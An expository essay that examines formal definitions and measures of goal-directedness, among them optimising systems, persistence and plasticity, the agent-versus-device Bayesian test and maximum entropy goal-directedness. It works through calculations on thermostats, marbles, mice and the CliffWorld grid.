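Nagel wanted to exclude the marble, but Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system includes it. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines such a system as one that tends to move from a large set of configurations, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The system includes everything involved, such as a ball and its valley or builders and their house, so the definition doesn't require anyone to identify which part is doing the optimising.

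A ball in a valley is a weak optimising system, because it recovers from a shove but a barrier stops it. A larger system that includes a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom can cope with the barrier as well. A satellite is not an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle and a rock that lies on a beach aren't optimising systems either, because they stay as they are rather than move from a larger set of configurations into a smaller one.

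Flint does not consider the ball a false positive, because he treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within the optimising systems. A tree is an optimising system but not an agent. Agents might be distinguished by a property he calls retargetability, which a system has if some microscopic change would give it a different target and leave it just as robust. Altering a few memory cells in the robot could make it take the ball to the top of the hill, but a tiny change to a ball in a valley generally won't give it a new target. The tree falls in between, since giving it leaves of another shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

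The thermostat does well on retargetability, since a small turn of the dial gives it a new target. But so does a marble in a long, nearly level tray whose tilt is set by a screw. A slight turn of the screw sends the marble to the other end from anywhere in the tray, and it returns there after every nudge, yet nobody would say that the turn had given the marble a new goal.

Flint also applies the definition to a short program that finds the square root of two. The program starts with an estimate x and repeatedly replaces it:

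x ← x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

Each step moves the estimate downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² equals 2. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the estimate still converges on the right answer, whereas changing a variable in a running program normally makes it crash or give a wrong result.

Flint takes the starting set to be every number the computer can represent, but working through the rule gives a smaller set. Positive estimates below about 15.9 lead to the square root of two, and negative estimates of the same size lead to minus the square root of two. An estimate of exactly zero stays there because the slope is zero. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step overshoots by more than the last, so the estimate alternates between positive and negative numbers of growing size, like the light-chasing machine when its correction is too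 strong.

The program is still an optimising system, though its basin is smaller than the essay claims. But the example shows that the goal adds little for someone who has the code. "It is looking for the square root of two" is a good summary for most positive starting values but gives the wrong prediction for −1.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition and tried to measure the two signs. Their persistence compares an entity's moves with chance:

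P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the share of moves that would go towards the goal if the entity moved at random. An entity that always approaches the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0.

The proposed measure of plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of the best-fitting line when path length is plotted against starting distance. If each extra unit of distance adds only one unit to the path, Q is 1. Checking whether the entity reaches the same end from different starting points would not be enough, because even a random walk eventually reaches every point on a line or a plane with no barriers.

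They applied both measures to films of *E. coli* swimming in a channel with a rising concentration of an attractant. In one stretch, 14,329 of 27,560 moves (about 52%) went up the gradient. With R at one half, that gives a persistence of 0.04, and most of the channel gave similar figures. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another. The bacteria cannot digest the attractant, so if their goal was food, this was a case of Scheffler's missing goal object.

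The other subject was a person who moved a finger along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid on a metal plate to find a hidden source of heat. Over 40 runs, persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within four grid units of the source, roughly the distance at which the person could feel the heat, and mostly lower farther out. Plasticity was only 0.18, because each extra unit of distance added nearly six steps to the path.

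Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components, persistence and plasticity. The bacterium scored low on persistence and high on plasticity, and the person scored the reverse. The conclusion that the components are partly independent is less secure than the conclusion that goal-directedness comes in degrees. The bacterial plasticity figures include only bacteria that reached the finishing line while the camera was following them, which favours short paths, particularly among bacteria that started far away. The person's plasticity figure is calculated by comparing steps along grid lines with straight-line distance, so even a perfect search for a source placed diagonally would score below 1. Lee and McShea also warn against comparing the two species, because the tasks were so different.

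Lee and McShea also say that no score can settle whether a system is goal-directed, and the minimal systems support this. If the linked thermostat starts three degrees too cold and then three degrees too warm, and we count three moves each time, all six moves go towards the set point, so its persistence and plasticity are both 1. A thermostat that is stuck on makes three moves towards the set point and three away from it, and scores 0. The reversed thermostat scores −1. Lee and McShea would treat a negative score as randomness, although this device responds to every reading and is never random.

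A marble sinking through honey to the bottom of a bowl also moves towards its "goal" at every step. If the slope counts as guidance, like the chemical that guides the bacterium, R is one half and persistence is a perfect 1. If the slope counts as a constraint, like the wall of a dish, even a marble with no goal would always move downwards. R is then 1, and persistence is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The measurer has to decide how to count the slope before calculating anything, and Nagel and Bedau were mostly arguing about that decision.

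The scores also depend on how the measurer defines distance from the goal, which is easy to overlook when the goal is a place. Lee and McShea suggest applying the measures to other kinds of change, such as changes in the temperature of a house. A sorting program illustrates this dependence. The program runs through a list, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until no such pair remains. It changes 2 4 1 3 to 2 1 4 3, then to 2 1 3 4, and finally to 1 2 3 4.

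If the score is the number of neighbouring pairs in the right order, it goes 2, 1, 2, 3, and the program appears to accept a setback for a later gain, much like an animal that walks away from food to get round a fence. There is no setback if the score is instead the number of all pairs in the wrong order, neighbours or not, which falls from 3 to 2, 1 and 0. Persistence is 0.4 on the first score, which a random swap of neighbours would improve four times in nine on average, and 1 on the second.

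The code has no instructions for waiting for a reward or finding a way around an obstacle. If the program cannot move one number, the numbers on either side can never pass it. The program will therefore sort each side separately, and the whole list will stay out of order if any number started on the wrong side.

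## Comparing a goal description with a reflex description

"It puts lists in order" and "it swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order" are both true of the sorting program. The test by Orseau and colleagues compares these two kinds of description, the first in terms of a goal and the second in terms of a device. It uses a record of a system's inputs and actions to check how well each kind predicts the actions, then calculates the probability that the system is an agent (better described by a goal) rather than a device. Including device descriptions allows for the possibility that the system has no goal, which Baker and colleagues' model did not.

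### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

A device description is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, based on what the system has received and done so far. Nobody knows in advance which rule is right, so the test uses many rules, with weights that add up to 1. The evidence for the device side is the weighted average of the probabilities that the rules give to the recorded actions:

M_device = Σ w_d × P(actions | inputs, device d)

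The evidence for the agent side is a weighted average over candidate goals:

M_agent = Σ w_u × P(actions | inputs, goal u)

Each goal is a utility function u. Predicting behavior from it requires working out the best action at every step for a system with that goal. If the system had to take the best action every time, a single mistake would rule the goal out. Orseau and colleagues therefore assume that it takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the rest. If several actions tie for best, it chooses among them at random. They treat every error rate ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely and average over them.

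Both sides start with a probability of one half, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

There is no third option. If neither side predicts a record well, the verdict goes to whichever does less badly.

### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right through the grid. The agent side has four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. The device side uses tables that give a move for each of 24 situations, defined by what lies in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing or one of the balloons) and the direction of the last move.

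There are about 280 trillion such tables, even if none of them ever errs, but a formula avoids going through them. Suppose the triangle was in one situation T times and took the A possible actions T₁, T₂, … T_A times. If every set of probabilities for those actions is equally likely beforehand, the evidence from that situation is

(A − 1)! × T₁! × T₂! × … × T_A! / (T + A − 1)!

The device evidence is the product over all situations, and it is highest when the triangle always did the same thing in the same situation.

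The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the evidence for each description. Lower values are better, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Movement | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
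| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The straight run favours an agent by about 940 to 1, while the clumsy route to the blue balloon favours one by about 98,000 to 1, because the clumsy route was longer and a table of reflexes predicted it badly. The probability therefore does not measure how well the triangle pursued its goal.

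The verdict on the switching triangle depended on whether the candidate agents could change goals. When each agent had to keep one goal throughout, the agent side scored 92.14 and the device side was far ahead. Orseau and colleagues then allowed a change of goal with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, which lowered the agent side's score to 30.30 and reversed the verdict, even though the record was the same. The allowance is reasonable because people change their minds.

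For the random moves, the test gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. But both descriptions scored worse than a model that gives each direction a one-in-four chance, which would have scored 138.63.

These verdicts match what most people would probably say about the movements. But an experimenter supplied the moves, so the trials show only that the test agrees with how the movements look. They can't show that it separates systems with goals from systems without them.

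The result also depended partly on the choice of candidates. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that this loses its appeal beside the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Their test did not compare those two descriptions, because every goal on the list was a balloon. The reflexes on the list could respond only to the cell directly ahead, whereas Braitenberg's vehicles detect a lamp from a distance and reach it by reflex. If the device tables had included the direction of the nearest balloon, they would presumably have predicted the straight run much better.

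### The thermostat on its knife edge

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case between the two descriptions, but they did not calculate a result for it. The following calculation applies their formulas to the thermostat from the worked example and its standard record of 20 correct actions.

The device side has two situations, cold and warm. After a cold reading the thermostat heated ten times out of ten, so the formula gives 10!/11!, or 1/11. Multiplying the predicted probabilities for the ten steps gives the same result. The probability of "heat" starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one heating step and 3/4 after two, and reaches 10/11 for the tenth. The warm readings give another 1/11, so the device evidence is 1/121.

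For a goal that recommends one of the two actions at each step, and that fits k of the T actions, averaging over the error rates gives

1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to place k correct actions among T steps. The goal of keeping the room in range fits all 20, which gives 1/21. This is larger than 1/121 because one error rate covers both readings. The predictions climb from 1/2 to 20/21 in a single run, while on the device side they start again from 1/2 for the second reading.

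However, the goal has to share its weight with the other candidates. A goal of keeping the heater on, for example, fits only 10 of the 20 actions, which makes its likelihood 184,756 times smaller. If one of N equally weighted goals fits and the others contribute almost nothing, the agent evidence is 1/(21N), and

P(agent) = 121 / (121 + 21N)

| Goals on the list | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
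| 1 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 26 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Adding a sixth goal, which the thermostat does not pursue, makes it more probably a device than an agent. The length of the record matters just as much. With 50 readings of each kind, the device evidence is 1/(51 × 51) and the agent evidence for N goals is 1/(101N), so the two are equal at about 26 goals. With n readings of each kind, they are equal at (n + 1)²/(2n + 1) goals, or roughly n/2. If a thermostat acted once a minute, a day's record would favor the agent description even with a list of 360 goals, although the thermostat itself would not have changed.

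All of this assumes that the list leaves out the exact opposite goal, keeping the room out of range. The error rate can be anything up to 1, so the agent side can include a system that has this goal but errs every time. That system behaves just like a working thermostat, so the opposite goal also has a likelihood of 1/21. If it replaces one of the useless goals on a list of ten, the probability of an agent rises from 0.37 to 0.54, and the test divides that probability equally between two contradictory goals. The problem is much smaller in the balloon grid, where a triangle that always errs usually has several wrong moves to choose from, so assuming that it always errs predicts little about which move it will make. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) accept a similar symmetry in a later measure of their own.

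A natural repair is to allow only error rates below one half, so that the opposite goal contributes almost nothing. But this also doubles the likelihood of the right goal to about 2/21, because no weight goes to high error rates, and the break-even point for 20 steps moves from about 6 goals to about 12. A repair made for good reasons therefore also changes the verdict for lists of between about 6 and 12 goals.

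The original version has a worse problem with broken thermostats. Suppose the list contains four goals: the room in range, the room out of range, the heater on and the heater off. Each of the four fixed policies fits one goal perfectly and fits its opposite at an error rate of 1. The working thermostat, the reversed one and both stuck ones all get a 0.74 probability of being an agent. The original version also gives a false positive for a coin-tosser that happens to heat five times after each kind of reading. The coin-tosser scores 0.66 because a single error rate of one half describes it more compactly than two separate error rates do.

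These results arise because the device side has a separate error rate for each reading. The general definition doesn't require this, as Orseau and colleagues allow the device side to be any probabilistic model. Suppose instead that the device side contains the four fixed policies, equally weighted, with one error rate for both readings, as on the goal side. Each policy then makes the same predictions as one of the four goals, so the verdict on the thermostat is exactly one half, favoring neither side, for every record of any length.

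### A single choice and a rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues object that a policy for a single two-way choice already has a very short description, so a goal cannot compress it further. The formulas support this objection. If a thermostat receives only cold readings and heats all 20 times, the device evidence is 1/21, and no goal can score higher than 1/21. The probability of an agent therefore never exceeds one half, regardless of the list or the length of the record. Kenton and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, a test that even a system with one choice can pass or fail.

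A defender can reply that a system this simple should produce a near tie, as McCarthy's comparison with a very short cryptogram suggests. The objection also weakens quickly as the number of situations grows. A thermostat that distinguishes ten temperatures has 1,024 possible fixed policies. Even if both sides use a single error rate, limited to values below one half, a goal that fits will beat the device side as long as the list has fewer than 1,024 goals. Each additional temperature doubles the number of policies, while "keep the room in range" stays the same length.

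The test would attribute a goal to AlphaGo's purely reactive policy network, whereas a criterion that required planning would not. A table of the network's reflexes would need an entry for every position, and because positions in Go seldom recur, past moves would be little use for predicting the next one with such a table. The description "it wants to win" covers every position. Orseau and colleagues give this only as an informal example, and they could hardly have calculated it, because the agent side of their formula requires the best move in every position, which nobody knows.

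Kenton and colleagues also object that the test considers only what a system actually does, so it may count a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent. Suppose the rock could have been any of 1,000 sizes, exactly one of them stops the water, and the rock's size counts as one action. The device side gives every size a probability of 1/1,000. The goal of stopping the water gives the right size a probability of 1/2, averaged over the error rates. If that is the only goal on the list, the test gives a probability of 0.998 that the rock is an agent.

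Nobody would have listed that goal before seeing the rock in the pipe, so the false positive comes from choosing the goal to fit the result. A fair list removes it. There could be a pipe for every size of rock, and listing one goal for each of the 1,000 sizes lowers the agent evidence to exactly 1/1,000. The verdict is then one half, the same as before anyone looked. It is not "no", because a rock that rolled there and a plug that somebody cut to measure would leave the same record. To tell them apart, an observer would have to try the object in other pipes or find out where it came from.

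### Which goals belong on the list

For the ideal version of the test, Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the hand-made list with every computable device and every computable utility function, and halving the weight for each extra bit in the description. A long record then outweighs the initial weights among the devices. But a device can be any program, including one that takes a goal and computes how to achieve it. An agent's shortest description as a device is therefore never longer than the description of its goal plus the fixed length of that planning program.

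To penalise imitation more heavily, they consider weights that also penalise computing time. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent's planning time is not penalised and everything may look like an agent. They propose to compensate by penalising a goal's length twice. For a goal that takes 20 bits to describe, the second penalty divides its weight by about a million. They offer the doubling as an example and do not derive it, so whether a borderline system counts as an agent could depend on which multiplier someone chooses.

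McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) report a theorem in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best way to achieve some goal in some imagined environment. The proof, in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), constructs an environment in which the system can succeed only by always doing exactly what it in fact does. On this reading, a thermostat that is stuck on behaves as if switching off even once would put its goal permanently out of reach. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a description would often be useful, and say that their framework cannot rank one description above another.

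The 2018 test can rank them through its weights. A made-to-order goal has to spell out every action, so it should be as long as the table of reflexes and have no advantage over it. This works if both sides treat errors alike, but it fails with the formula from the balloon grid. For example, if a ten-temperature thermostat is observed following an arbitrary table of reflexes through ten readings of each temperature, and the list of goals includes a made-to-order one for each of the 1,024 policies, the odds favor the agent side by about 500,000 to 1.

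The test deals better with goals that are too easy to satisfy. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. But a system that is indifferent between heating and not heating would choose at random, so this goal gives the 20 recorded actions a probability of less than one in a million. Abel and colleagues also mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C, which one can describe as having the goal of doing so. The weights don't help to exclude this goal, because it is as short as any other. They conclude that some further principle has to determine which goals are meaningful, and in the 2018 test the list does this.

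Even people who agree about which goals are meaningful can divide them up differently. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse's goal is to eat this cheese or any cheese, and to eat it now or only to claim it for later. The thermostat's goal can also be divided. With a list of eight goals, one of which fits the thermostat, the probability that it is an agent is 0.42 after 20 steps. If someone splits "the room in range" into a comfortable room for the children, a comfortable room for the cat and a room that is good for the piano, all three goals imply the same actions. Three goals out of ten now fit, and the probability rises to 0.63. The verdict changes even though the system is the same, and the test can avoid this only if the three goals share the weight of the original.

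Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replace the list of goals with random draws. They repeatedly assign random rewards and find the best policy for them. A policy's score is how often it is found this way, divided by how often it would come up in random draws of policies. In the thermostat example, if each combination of reading and action gets its own random reward, all four fixed policies come up equally often and each scores 1. If the rewards depend only on whether the room ends in range, the working and reversed thermostats score 2 and the stuck ones score 0. Drawing goals at random removes the need to list them, but someone still has to decide what the rewards may depend on, and for the thermostat that decision determines the score.

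## Scoring behaviour by how well a utility function predicts it

Neither Xu and Rivera's score nor MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy goal-directedness requires a list of goals. To calculate the latter, the user names one utility function and measures how much better it predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does. The calculation doesn't involve comparison with a device description. The result is a number rather than a yes or no, and a system can score high for one goal and zero for another.

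### From a goal to a prediction

A goal predicts behaviour only if we also assume something about how well the system pursues it. Orseau and colleagues assume a constant error rate. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every level of expected utility that some policy could attain. For each level, they use the maximum-entropy policy, which is the most random policy that attains it, so they assume nothing else about the system.

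For a single decision, these policies give action d in situation s the probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

where the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The rationality parameter, β, plays the same role as in Baker and colleagues' model, but here it can also be zero, which makes every action equally likely, or negative, which favours the worst action.

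The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (log π_β(D | inputs) − log 1/A) ]

Here D is the action the system takes, A is the number of actions it could have taken, and the sum runs over all its decisions. The first logarithm is higher when the predicted probability of the system's action is higher, and the second is the score of a uniform guess. The logarithms are natural, as in the balloon trials, so the unit is the nat.

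The best β is easy to find because the slope of the predictive score in β is the system's expected utility minus that of π_β. The best prediction therefore comes from the π_β whose expected utility equals the system's. If the system makes several decisions in a row, the calculation works backwards from the last one, adding to each action's immediate utility a softened maximum of the utility that could follow.

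### The mouse, the thermostat and the marble

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it or away from it. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best β is ln 2, which predicts that move with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β) = 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's move is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A uniform guess gives ln 1/2, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best β is infinite, the prediction is certain and correct, and the score is 0.69 nats.

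MacDermott and colleagues did not score a thermostat, but the worked thermostat has the same structure as the mouse. The reading corresponds to the position of the cheese, the heater's action to the move, and a room in range to getting the cheese. Both have two equally likely situations and two actions, of which exactly one is right in each situation. A device of this kind that takes the right action with probability p scores

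ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Device | Probability of the right action | Score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Thermostat that errs one time in five | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck on or stuck off | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed thermostat | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The stuck thermostats score zero here, unlike in the agent-or-device test, because the goal is fixed in advance, and the goal of keeping the room's temperature in range does not help predict the behaviour of a stuck switch.

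The working thermostat scores 13.9 nats over the 20 steps of the standard record. Since e^13.9 is about a million, this is equivalent to a coin-tosser having a one-in-a-million chance of matching the record. The score is evidence that the behaviour isn't luck, but not that it is more than a reflex. As a result, the thermostat is no longer the borderline case it was for Orseau and colleagues, and it gets the highest score per decision possible for a device with two actions.

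If we release a marble on the left or right side of a bowl with equal probability, and count the direction it rolls as its decision, it scores 0.69, the same as the thermostat. This is because it always rolls in the one direction that leads to the bottom. If we release it at one of 360 points around a round bowl and distinguish 360 directions, it scores ln 360, or 5.9, more than eight times the thermostat's score. A marble makes no decisions, but the formula accepts any variable that someone nominates as one. The marble, which is the case that troubled Nagel, is therefore a false positive here as well.

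The calculation also needs more than a record of behaviour, because it depends on what the other actions would have led to. In the standard record, the thermostat never took a wrong action, so the record doesn't show what would have followed one. If the room had stayed in range whatever the heater did, the same 20 actions would score zero. MacDermott and colleagues list the need for access to the environment as a limitation, since someone has to be able to try different policies in it.

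When only recorded behaviour is available, they replace the expectation over the policy with an average over the record, and call the result an unbiased estimate. But it is biased upward for an agent that chooses by tossing a coin. The agent's true score is zero, but β is fitted to the record, so every 20-step record without exactly ten right actions scores above zero, which happens about 82% of the time. The excess is small (0.02 nats per step for 12 right actions out of 20) and shrinks as the record gets longer.

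### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

Utility functions have no natural unit, so doubling all the utilities shouldn't change a score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding any constant, leaves their score unchanged. If β were fixed at 1, the score would depend on the scale of the utilities. Doubling them would raise the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018 for the mouse that always goes towards the cheese, and lower it from −0.53 to −0.82 for the mouse that does so with probability 0.8, though neither mouse's behaviour would have changed. When β is free to vary, doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the score the same.

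The multiplier can be negative, however, and multiplying by −1 turns the goal of keeping the room in range into the goal of keeping it out of range. The theorem therefore implies that every policy scores the same for a goal and for its opposite, which is why the reversed thermostat scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, and missing the cheese every time by accident is as unlikely as getting it every time.

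For readers who find this odd, MacDermott and colleagues offer a signed variant that multiplies the score by −1 if the system does worse than a random policy. The reversed thermostat then scores −0.69. This is a sensible answer to whether the device pursues a room in range, but it helps less with whether the device has a goal at all. When nobody knows the utility function, they take the highest score over all the utility functions of some chosen outcome. If the outcome is whether the room is in range, only three of these functions differ by more than scale: one prefers it in range, one prefers it out of range and one is indifferent. Even in the signed variant, the reversed thermostat scores +0.69 for the function that prefers the room out of range. The score would be the same whether an installer had crossed two wires by mistake or a saboteur had wanted the room uncomfortable.

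Another theorem bounds the score. It is never below zero, because a uniform guess is always among the candidate predictions and the best candidate can't do worse than that. It is never above the sum of ln A over all the decisions, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. A system reaches the upper bound if it follows the unique optimal policy or the unique worst one. When several policies are optimal, the score can be lower. If half of all days were so mild that either action kept the room in range, the working thermostat would still never fail, but its average score would fall to 0.35 because knowing its goal wouldn't help predict what the heater does on those days.

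The remaining property is that a system scores zero for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the uniform guess, which is also the baseline subtracted to get the score. Dennett's lectern therefore scores zero, at least if it can't move.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. They prove this by assigning each intermediate state the average utility of the final outcomes that follow from it, so any prediction based on a goal about the final outcome can also be made from a goal about the intermediate one.

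This bears on Scheffler's problem of too many goals. If the people in the room are comfortable 90% of the time when the temperature is in range and 20% of the time when it isn't, their comfort is a rescaled version of the temperature goal, and the thermostat scores 0.69 for both. A thermostat that holds the room at exactly 20 °C, for people who would be content with anything from 18 to 22 °C, can score higher for temperature than for comfort, even if the manufacturer intended it to keep people comfortable.

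### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 0.3 probability of carrying the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The goal square gives a reward of 10, the cliff squares −10 and all the others −1.

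Each policy received two scores. One used the true reward as the utility function. The other used a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units to assign a utility to every square, and an algorithm adjusted the network and β together to predict the policy as well as it could.

The first experiment added errors to an optimal policy. At an error rate of 0.1, the policy acts at random on about one step in ten.

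| Error rate | Score for the true reward | Score with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. But the score for the true reward is already very low at an error rate of 0.1, whereas an optimal policy scored 37.8 in the second experiment. A thermostat that errs one time in ten loses only about half its score. The drop is probably so steep here because of the cliff. A system trying to earn this reward should make most of its mistakes where they lose little reward, but these policies err as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. The prediction can allow for mistakes beside the cliff only by assuming a very incompetent agent. The network can fit the same behaviour better because it can assign the cliff a milder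 penalty.

If that is right, the measure depends on the kind of mistakes as well as their number. A robot whose motor slips at random would score much lower than one that makes as many mistakes but is careful near the edge, though both may be trying equally hard to reach the corner.

In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used optimal policies but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, along the top row and the last column.

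| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They report that the score for the true reward fell as the task became easier, although it rose slightly at the last step. They attribute the fall to more policies doing well when the goal is larger, which makes doing well weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The mild days have the same effect on the thermostat.

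The other score stayed high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. With four goal squares, the measure therefore gives a higher score to a narrower goal than the one the experimenters used to compute the policy. The true goal is rarely known, but here it is, and it shows that the measure correctly detects a goal but identifies the wrong one. Longer observation would not have corrected this, because the policy does not head for the farther squares when it can reach the nearest ones. Blocking off the nearest squares would have shown whether it would go to the others.

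If the network can represent the true reward, the unknown-utility score should be at least as high as the score computed with the true reward, because the true reward is then one of the options. With one goal square, however, it was lower, at 34.3 against 37.8. The algorithm can get stuck at a local optimum, so MacDermott and colleagues describe its result as a lower bound.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

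Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any such measure is objective. They changed the mouse's surroundings to produce cases in which random and optimal behaviour are the same. They argue that, without qualification, a behavioural definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

In one case there is no cheese, so the mouse can't affect whether it gets any. The theorem about influence therefore applies, and the mouse's score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this in a footnote but object that zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true but mostly harmless, because all the behaviours score zero. It would be a problem only if someone divided each score by the maximum to get a percentage, which would mean dividing zero by zero, as with the persistence of the marble in honey.

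The missing cheese raises a different difficulty, the one Scheffler identified. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze also scores zero for getting cheese, and a person who looks for the Holy Grail scores zero for finding it. These look like false negatives. A defender can choose another outcome, such as how many corners the mouse has checked, and the score will rise. But then the mouse gets credit for wanting to check corners, when it wants cheese.

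The cheese-craving stone is an easier case. If it has only one possible action, the upper bound on its score is ln 1, which is zero. If we pretend that it chooses between left and right, the score is still zero, because the stone never moves and its choice has no influence. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the theorem may already cover the stone and treat it as a step towards their next example.

That example replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the theorem might not apply, depending on how one models the situation. They have a point about the wording, because the theorem assumes that there is no causal path from the decision to the utility, and a modeller could reasonably include one, since the mouse's move determines where it is when it falls in. But if every policy ends with the same utility, the score is zero with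 or without that path, because there is only one attainable level of utility and the most random policy at that level is the uniform guess. The theorem's proof uses the same step.

The result changes only if the utility function distinguishes the two routes, for instance by rewarding an earlier arrival. A mouse that always took the shorter route would then get a positive score, which seems right.

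All three cases therefore get zero. The rock that happens to fit a pipe is a harder case for this measure. With the same 1,000 possible sizes as before, treating its size as the decision gives it a score of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Unlike the cheese-craving stone, this rock affects the outcome, so the theorem doesn't guarantee it a score of zero.

### Which variables to measure

MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which outcomes are measured. At one extreme, if the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They therefore don't think that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be informative.

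The thermostat shows how rich the class has to be. The table gives the highest score over all utility functions of three different things.

| Policy | Whether the room is in range | The heater's action | The reading and the action together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Reversed | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Stuck on | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Stuck off | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A utility function that depends only on the action can't predict the working thermostat, which heats half the time. If the function can also depend on the reading, it can reward exactly what each device does, so all four get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding the system's actions from the outcomes they measure. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative, but such a penalty wouldn't exclude "keep the heater on", because it is too simple.

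A system's score will be misleadingly low if it is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score shows a lack of evidence for a goal, which need not mean that the goal is absent. The score also depends on how finely someone divides the variables. If the heater had four settings, with one right for each reading, a thermostat that always chose correctly would score ln 4, or 1.39, twice as much as before.

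The choice of inputs can determine whether a system looks incompetent or undirected. Suppose a thermostat always acts correctly on its sensor's reading, but the reading is wrong one time in five. If the model includes only the true temperature and the heater, the thermostat takes the right action with probability 0.8 and scores 0.19. If the model also includes the sensor's reading, the thermostat always takes the best action given its information and scores 0.69.

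This matters for larger systems, whose capabilities no one knows. Arghal and colleagues found that their language model chose the best step less often as mazes became larger and more cluttered. This was probably because the mazes were harder, but a behavioural score alone can't rule out weaker goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a later method by Everitt and colleagues, who estimate a system's capabilities in controlled tests and then compare its behaviour with the best that a system with those capabilities could do.

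### Which situations the system meets

The score also depends on where the system spends its time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they differ at the start and so visit different states. For example, a maze might have two wings, each with 100 forks and a piece of cheese to win or lose at every fork. Two mice both go straight to the cheese at every fork in the left wing and wander at random in the right wing. They differ only at the entrance, where one turns left and the other right. The mouse that turns left scores about 69 nats for getting cheese and the mouse that turns right scores zero, although they would behave identically at all 200 forks.

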